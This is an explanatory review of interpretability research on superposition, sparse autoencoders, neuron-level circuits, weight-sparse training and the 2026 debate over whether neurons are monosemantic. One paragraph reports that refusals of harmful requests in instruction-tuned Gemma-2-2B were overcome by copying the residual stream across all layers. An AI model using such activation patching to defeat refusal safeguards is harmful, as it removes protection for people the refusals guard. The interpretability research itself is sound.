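Feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is absent. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is present 1% of the time, a given feature appears with at least one of the other four in 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of cases. If each is present 50% of the time, this rises to 94%. Rare features can share dimensions because they rarely interfere with each other.

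### What the toy model predicts

According to the model, a network should store more features per dimension as features become rarer, and an important feature is more likely to have its own dimension. The best solution changes abruptly. In the simplest case, with two features and one dimension, it jumps from dropping one feature to storing both in opposite directions.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

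Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. A feature in the pentagon scores 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, as expected when five features share two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions like this one and especially at ½, where two features point in opposite directions. The researchers suspected that this regular geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model.

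The experiments by Elhage and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that language models use it. They defined the features themselves, made them independent and trained the network only to reproduce them, whereas the features of real text are correlated and have no agreed definition. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could have fewer features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. A rotation could then recover the features, which is impossible in superposition because there are more features than axes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors aligning features with neurons during training, but this effect is weak when features rarely occur together.

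A neuron can also represent an intermediate quantity in a calculation. For example, a network could multiply x and y using xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. A neuron that helps compute (x + y)² responds when either x or y is large, so it looks polysemantic even though the network has only two inputs to represent. Other neurons may respond to a single concept that people don't recognise. Some may be polysemantic by accident. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that even the neurons of a network with random weights may be polysemantic.

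### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

If superposition is the right explanation, a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a list much longer than the number of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that list. It turns an activation vector x into a longer vector f and then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each entry of f, called a latent, multiplies one column of W_dec, and these columns are the learned features. A common version minimises

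‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises activity, much like the penalty Cetin and colleagues used on neurons. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero.

The sparsity of f is therefore partly a design choice. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and 64 latents per input dimension. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this gives 262,144 latents, of which at most 0.012% are active on any token. That figure would be the same whether the model represented 5 features at a time or 500. A more useful measure is how accurately the autoencoder can rebuild the activations with a given number of latents.

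Even an accurate copy does not show that the latents are the units the model itself uses. Researchers usually support that claim by checking whether people or language models can describe what activates each latent.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested that kind of evidence on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of several versions of each model:

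- The normal trained model.
- The model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings kept.
- The model as it was before training.
- The trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that no word looks the same twice.

The last version was a control that should make the latents meaningless. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in passages of text. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgement would score 1.

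In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped at every layer tested, while the control scored near chance. The rebuilt activations were also broadly similar in accuracy for both models. In small models, the latents of randomised networks scored noticeably lower than those of trained ones. Other researchers had earlier found that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

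A random network can produce describable latents because it processes the same token consistently. If "Tuesday" always enters as the same vector, random layers tend to turn it into similar vectors each time, and a latent can learn to detect them. Describing that latent as responding to "Tuesday" would be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about weekdays.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, the spread was mostly lower and didn't increase with depth, so most of their latents probably detect one token or a few.

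A good description score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The latents of trained models may still be real features, but showing this takes other evidence, such as how changing them affects the model's output.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such effects to compare how many neurons and how many autoencoder latents a model needs for a task. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

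The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. The four sentence types varied in difficulty. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each type, Arora and colleagues selected units using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. They measured performance by m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

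They judged a circuit C by setting all candidate units outside it to their average activation:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the full model and m(∅) is the result with all candidate units set to their averages. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. A second test, called completeness, sets the circuit's own units to their averages and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

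### Finding the neurons that matter

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at every token, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, far too many to ablate one by one. They estimated each neuron's contribution instead:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activation between a sentence x and its counterpart x′, such as the singular and plural versions. The second is how steeply m changes with that activation. A neuron gets a low score if its activation is the same in both sentences or if it has no influence on m.

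The slope at a single point can be misleading because a deep network is far from linear. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations. Using ten points takes ten backward passes, and the result can still be noisy.

Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs a single backward pass. RelP computes the slope as if parts of the network were linear. It holds the attention weights, the RMSNorm divisor and the sigmoid factor in SiLU constant at their values for the current input. It also halves the slope wherever the network multiplies two quantities, as a gated neuron does. For a product a·b, ordinary slopes credit each factor with ab, or 2ab in total, so halving them makes the credits add up to the actual product. These changes affect only which neurons are chosen, and the researchers ran the final tests on the unchanged model.

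### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on average over the four sentence types. That is roughly 0.01% of the candidates in a five-token sentence. Circuits of autoencoder latents needed about as many units. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection. Arora and colleagues report that further tests on two Gemma 2 models with a different collection supported the same conclusion.

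Neurons looked much worse in earlier work, and two changes in method account for most of the difference. The first was measuring neuron activations instead of the feed-forward block's output, which earlier comparisons often used. The output mixes all neurons together, so even one active neuron can change every channel. Switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder latents still had a small advantage with integrated gradients, but the second change, replacing integrated gradients with RelP, removed it.

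Arora and colleagues measured only influence on the choice between two verb forms, so their result doesn't mean that only 200 neurons are active. Szatkowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B loses accuracy once much more than half of its neuron activations are zero. Arora and colleagues instead held the other neurons at their averages, which preserves any constant contribution those neurons make. The attention heads also kept working normally, so the 200 neurons don't do the task alone. The same is true of autoencoders trained on the feed-forward output, so that comparison is fair.

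The comparison also favored the autoencoders. An autoencoder never copies the activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues counted the leftover error as a single unit in the circuit. That unit, which has no equivalent in a circuit of neurons, can contain any amount of information, and nobody knows what it means.

On this evidence, learned features have no clear advantage in sparsity over neurons. The result might differ with better autoencoders or on tasks less simple than subject-verb agreement, which has only two possible answers. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of learned feature with neuron activations.

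The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They report this as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of their stated maximum of 500,000. A person could perhaps read descriptions of 200 neurons, but could not follow a diagram of 100,000 connections.

### The capital of Texas

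A second test used a two-step question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders, which imitate feed-forward blocks with learned sparse features, to study such questions in another model. They reported separate features for the step from Dallas to Texas and the step from Texas to Austin.

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to select 257 neurons for this question, then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which existing software had written. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept "state". Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

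Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this kind. This is strong evidence that the neuron matters for the second step. The account of the whole circuit is less certain, because the researchers chose 23 neurons partly for being easy to understand and left the other 234 unexplained. They also manually excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits.

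Learned features can also mislead researchers about the steps a model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of true-or-false operations whose real circuit is known. In that model, transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. A researcher reading the transcoder would then conclude that the model answers directly when it actually goes through an intermediate step. Tracing neurons avoids this error because it doesn't replace any part of the model with a learned imitation.

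### Widespread activity in Gemma-2-2B

A small exploratory project on Google's Gemma-2-2B found the same contrast between activity and influence. Most of the model's 239,616 neurons had no obvious pattern. Depending on the layer, neurons typically exceeded the activity threshold on 10% to 25% of tokens. The researcher compared prompts that differed in one detail and scored each neuron by its change in activation times its slope. This is the score that Arora and colleagues used, without the linear approximations.

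Copying the activations of the 100 top-ranked neurons from one prompt into another shifted the score towards the first prompt's answer by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for 100 random neurons. In a prompt that should lead to Austin, changing one neuron in layer 19 raised the score of "Sacramento" by 5.7, which multiplied its odds by about 300 and raised its probability from near zero to 15.4%. In late layers, changing as few as five neurons could switch the top answer.

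The researcher selected these neurons because a small change in them should strongly affect the answer, so one would expect them to have larger effects than random neurons even if none of them had a clear meaning. The highest-scoring neurons did have sharper peaks of activity than average, with their largest values about 8 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4 for the average neuron. That makes them easier to examine but doesn't establish what they represent.

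Influence was sometimes more spread out. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, the same method shifted the scores by 5 to 7 points but didn't stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Overcoming the refusals required copying the residual stream across all layers and prompt positions. The project took about 20 hours and covered one small model family, so it is only weak evidence that factual answers and refusals differ in how concentrated influence is.

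### Training a model with few connections

The methods described so far look for sparse units in models that were not trained to have them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead forced most weights to zero during training, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels. This makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many neurons.

After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. Zeroed weights continued to receive updates, so they could become nonzero again if they became useful. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels.

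To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 Python tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They gave every neuron and channel an on-off switch, held switched-off units at their average activation, and trained the switches to leave on as few units as possible while the model still solved the task. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

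Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with equal pretraining performance. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which makes it attend to the opening mark. The head copies the second neuron's signal as its value, and that signal determines the closing mark.

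### A circuit that predicts a mistake

Another circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. The average also depends on the length of the text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

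Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. They could also make it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These are good tests because they used the full model and inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

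Only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training data, and in harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues spent about a day working on each of the three circuits they explained in detail.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests the models without choosing tasks first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim deleted one weight at a time and had a language model write a simple rule for the tokens where the deletion changed the predictions. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%.

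| Model | Passed on one new text sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they share an architecture. Sparse training made reliable explanations about six times as common, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable explanation of this kind.

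### The cost in capability

For a fixed total number of weights, allowing fewer nonzero ones made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted text better. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Part of the reason is that graphics chips multiply matrices in solid blocks, so they can't skip scattered zeros. The units that could process the nonzero weights individually are about 16 times slower on an Nvidia H100. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the extra computation is a trade-off for certainty, because a zero weight guarantees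 that two units don't interact directly.

Deleting weights after training would take far less compute, but it doesn't seem to simplify how the model works. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports tests on DeiT-B, an image classifier. Removing 70% of its weights made the circuits for recognising object classes larger, by 1.5 or 3.8 percentage points of all nodes, depending on the removal method. The circuits also used a slightly larger share of the surviving weights, though fewer weights in total because only 30% remained. Language models may behave differently.

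### Can small circuits mislead?

An Anthropic fellow repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that the sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on a third. The post also gives reasons to doubt that such circuits reflect what the full model does.

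In one test, the circuit had to predict arbitrary words, "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, where the full model would predict "he" or "she". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. Predicting the correct pronoun needed about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can apparently build a circuit for a task that the model never performs.

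In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training sentences always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the extracted circuits did rely on it and failed almost completely on these sentences.

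RMSNorm makes the search for circuits less reliable, because it amplifies the weak push towards the right answer from the few units that a circuit keeps. Holding RMSNorm's scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits.

The fellow set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. The post acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the method for extracting circuits, not sparse training itself. The successful predictions about long lists show that at least one of the circuits reflects the full model.

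In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that recent work on neurons has the same weakness, but hadn't checked. The weakness probably applies less to Arora and colleagues, who ranked neurons by estimated contribution rather than searching for a combination that gives the right answer. They also checked that the task fails without the selected neurons. Unlike Bushnaq and colleagues, they did not test their circuits against the most damaging combinations of removals.

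### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges". Before each attention or feed-forward block, one small network translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. The sparse model and the bridges are trained together to predict text, translate activations accurately, and keep the output the same when a run starts in one model and continues in the other.

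The researchers then changed one understandable channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In a string that began with a double quote, they set the channel for quote type to its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

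Gao and colleagues call these two examples, both in four-layer models, preliminary. The examples show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that controls the dense model. The dense model may compute that direction through different steps, since training rewarded the sparse model for matching activations and outputs, which different internal steps can produce.

Other evidence of similarity is indirect. The same tokens tend to be hard for both kinds of model, and both make the mistake with long lists. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to become as capable as the best dense ones. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow kinds of behaviour in large models, such as deception or refusal, but accept that some complex behaviour may have no simple description.

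## What single neurons and small subspaces represent

About 200 neurons are enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose between "is" and "are", but knowing which neurons matter doesn't tell us what they represent. Some researchers start from a property of text, such as being in French, and look for neurons that track it. Others start from a neuron and try to fully describe what it does. The second task is harder, because a neuron that tracks French perfectly may also respond to things nobody tested.

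### Looking for neurons that track a property

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started from properties in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They used probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons:

p = σ(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b), with at most k of the weights wᵢ nonzero

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, σ is the sigmoid function and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with a hundred, that neuron tracks the property by itself. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe uses more neurons, the information is spread over more of them.

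"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 properties in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some properties, such as whether text is in French, had what looked like a dedicated neuron. In the early layers, neurons that responded to word pairs such as "social security" also responded to many unrelated pairs, so only a combination of neurons identified a particular pair. Such a combination can be very precise. If three neurons each respond independently to a random 10% of word pairs, all three respond together to only about 0.1%.

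Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, though the trend didn't hold for every property. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, while for others, several neurons for narrower properties replaced one neuron for a broad property.

A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it or that the neuron has only one meaning. For example, if a neuron responds to both French and chemical formulas, a probe could use it to tell French from English very accurately. The probe's results would not reveal the neuron's response to formulas, because the data would include none.

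### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI started from the neurons instead. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), they tried to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, by automating both the writing and the checking:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation.
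2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and estimated the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
3. The researchers compared these simulated activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation between the real activations aₜ and the simulated activations sₜ, with ā and s̄ as their averages:

score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)²)

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. When test passages were drawn partly from each neuron's strongest activations and partly at random, 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, a correlation that accounts for about half of the variance. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons, or 0.2%, scored above 0.7.

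A low score can mean that the neuron has no single meaning, but it can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation or simulated a good one badly. The score can also be low when the simulation correctly predicts when the neuron is active but not how strongly. For example, a neuron might respond only to names of weekdays, with activations of 9, 1, 1 and 1 on four of them and 0 on four other words. The explanation "weekdays" is correct, but a simulation that gives every weekday a 5 and every other word a 0 scores only 0.52 and fails.

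### The claim that networks are already clean

Automated descriptions like these made neurons look like a poor basis for interpretation, and many researchers moved to learned features. By 2024 and 2025, learned features had problems too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text.

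Nick Cammarata, who started the automated project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, later reversed his position on neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers can study a network's neurons without first translating them into features. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image model from 2014 that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One of them, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it famous, now thinks it responds to a V shape that a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes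 inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a fox's face activates it but a dobermann's doesn't.

These further cases make the V shape a more convincing explanation than a label that fits only cats and cars, because a neuron that mixed cats and cars arbitrarily would not be expected to respond to pool tables. The essay's 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape, so it isn't a pure shape detector.

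A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point with a hypothetical neuron that tracks entropy. Its activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

### Recursive generalization and superposition

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it takes on meanings close to those it already has, and then meanings close to the new ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

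On the superposition account, features share a neuron because they seldom occur together, so they needn't have anything in common. Many arrangements would work about equally well, so which features share a neuron is close to arbitrary.

The two accounts differ on what should happen when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, it should pack more unrelated features into each neuron, while under recursive generalization its neurons should become broader but stay coherent. For example, it might have one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that smaller networks had broader neurons.

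Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture. Model size and training data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original was so hard to interpret. He attributes the difficulty to design problems that overloaded the later layers, together with weak tools. When he retrained the original design and tracked its least interpretable neurons, they seemed to be expanding to represent neighbouring concepts.

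This is good evidence about InceptionV1 if other people agree on which neurons are easy to interpret. Neurons in language models may be harder to interpret, because superposition should be most useful for features that are numerous and rare, and text contains an enormous number of rare names and facts.

Recursive generalization is also easy to claim after the fact, because almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. Cats can be linked to car seats, for example, because cats drink milk, milk comes from cows, cowhide becomes leather, and leather covers car seats. Such a chain is persuasive only if the neuron acquired the meanings in that order, which researchers can check by saving copies of the network during training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Researchers could also train the same network from several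 random starting points. If the meanings that share a neuron are paired arbitrarily, the pairings should change from run to run.

Cammarata rejects a second famous example. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, apparently for later use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Without such a neuron, the circuit isn't an example of superposition, and he knows of no other published circuit of that form. This removes a piece of evidence for superposition, but language models may still use it.

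### The audits of language models

The main evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also revisited GPT-2 XL, where Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

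| | OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL audit, 2026 | Qwen3-32B audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | all 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron poles |
| Criterion | simulated activations correlate above 0.7 with real ones | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The figures of 1.7% and 90% don't show that the interpretable share of neurons has risen, because they come from different models and use criteria that differ even more. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point on his blog, thezvi, though he considers the essay an important contribution. OpenAI's 2023 test required an explanation to predict how strongly a neuron responds to each token, whereas the 2026 audits required the things that activate a neuron to belong together. The weekday neuron described above would fail OpenAI's test but pass the audits.

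Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one meaning per pole, and many of those neurons could still have two meanings in total. This matters less for GPT-2 XL, whose GELU neurons never go below about −0.17 and so have practically no negative pole.

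The comparison within GPT-2 XL, from 1.7% to 70%, at least holds the model constant. It shows that the 2023 figure was a poor measure of how many neurons have a coherent meaning. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

Better tools also showed that some neurons' seemingly unrelated jobs were connected. A neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often responded when the next word was "boat". The software hadn't revealed this because it used only the preceding text. In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of random-looking characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. Decoding the strings and translating the Bengali showed that these were also words with "pr".

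These cases show that a neuron can look incoherent because nobody has studied it closely enough. But an investigator who keeps searching until the evidence fits a single meaning, and then stops, will usually find one. Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of autoencoder latents scored about as well in a randomised Pythia-6.9B as in the trained model. Auditing a random network by the same rules would show how often this kind of search finds a single meaning when the network has learned nothing.

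### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the sparse probing study, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

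Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing, for example whether related idioms in two languages count as one or two. He thinks that choice matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. He included a figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it weakens the 90% estimate. A neuron that detects both "iy" and "do it yourself" supports recursive generalization, but its activation doesn't show which of the two is in the text.

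*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how the number of meanings found in a neuron depends on the method. It breaks a neuron's behavior into small, testable conditions, clusters similar ones, and counts each cluster as a separate meaning. One neuron can have one cluster for causation and another for prepositions. A coarser grouping might merge them into a single role, such as linking parts of a sentence.

Weak activations are another source of disagreement. Cammarata says that including them mostly adds related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Considering only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, based on fairly small samples.

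But a weak activation that is hard to describe can still contribute to the model's output, and many small contributions can add up. So it matters whether weak activations change what the model does.

HeadTopics reports a more general caution from Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, that the findings haven't been peer reviewed. At the time of the essay, a promised companion paper with the technical details was also not yet available to outsiders.

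### The companion paper

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by Goodfire on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is a fuller version of his case and not an independent check.

To test whether weak activations matter, researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in every forward pass. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, perplexity would rise by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which make up about 6% of its activations.

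Some activations that look negligible when judged by average loss on ordinary text apparently matter for reasoning. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where the gate and up values are both negative. SiLU makes such gate values small, so these activations could easily be dismissed as unimportant.

Because it is hard to define a single meaning for a neuron, researchers looked at what the neuron does as well as the text that activates it. For each case, they traced which earlier parts of the model drive the neuron and which later parts use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes. Two quite different texts belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

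Most neurons had either one mode or one with far more causal importance than the rest. When a neuron had more than one important mode, it had only a few. A neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This defines "one job" more precisely than the essay did, and it partly answers Nanda. The grouping still needs a rule for how similar two circuits must be, and "most neurons" is a weaker claim than 90% of poles. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

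### How well the descriptions predict

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used a description to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate the neuron from random text.

Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text is easier than it sounds, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. Even a judge that is 95% accurate on both kinds of passage can be wrong about most of the passages it flags in practice. If the neuron is active in 1 passage out of 100, then in 10,000 passages the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct.

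A harder test used simulated activations, as in 2023, but measured their effect on the model. Removing a neuron makes predictions worse, and putting good simulated activations in its place should undo some of the damage. In outline, the measure is

recovery = (L_removed − L_simulated) / (L_removed − L_best)

where L_removed is the loss without the neuron, L_simulated is the loss with simulated activations and L_best is the lowest loss that this kind of replacement could reach. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulations recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. If removal raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was recoverable, the simulation would bring back about 0.058.

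This measure is better than correlation for judging whether a description captures what matters for the model's output, because it doesn't penalize errors that leave the output unchanged. It leaves out damage above the ceiling and gives little information about the weakly active cases. The 73% isn't comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which was the share of neurons that passed a threshold.

In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus. This would probably not have been possible if the descriptions only summarised the examples their author had seen. The result is strong evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but they may not cover everything that does.

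### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons concern the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, focuses mainly on neurons' outputs. A neuron's output always lies along a fixed vector, w, and only its size and sign vary with the text.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

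The neuron's strong activations are all negative, because its gate is open when its up value is below zero. It therefore adds a positive multiple of −w, the direction that represents "John". Interpreting w without checking the sign of the activations would give the wrong answer.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can respond to many inputs and still have one effect. Whether that makes the John neuron monosemantic depends on the definition, since its two uses have little in common besides the name.

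The J-lens, the tool used to read the output vectors, translates a vector into words. It works well for neurons that promote a particular word, but a neuron that adjusts something with no name, such as how sharply a later attention head attends, could be harder to recognise this way.

They also moved neuron outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. One would expect this, since layers only add to the residual stream. If meanings changed at every layer, researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

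Facts were more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be distributed across many neurons and still be readable, because the individual neurons are meaningful.

### Combinations and subspaces

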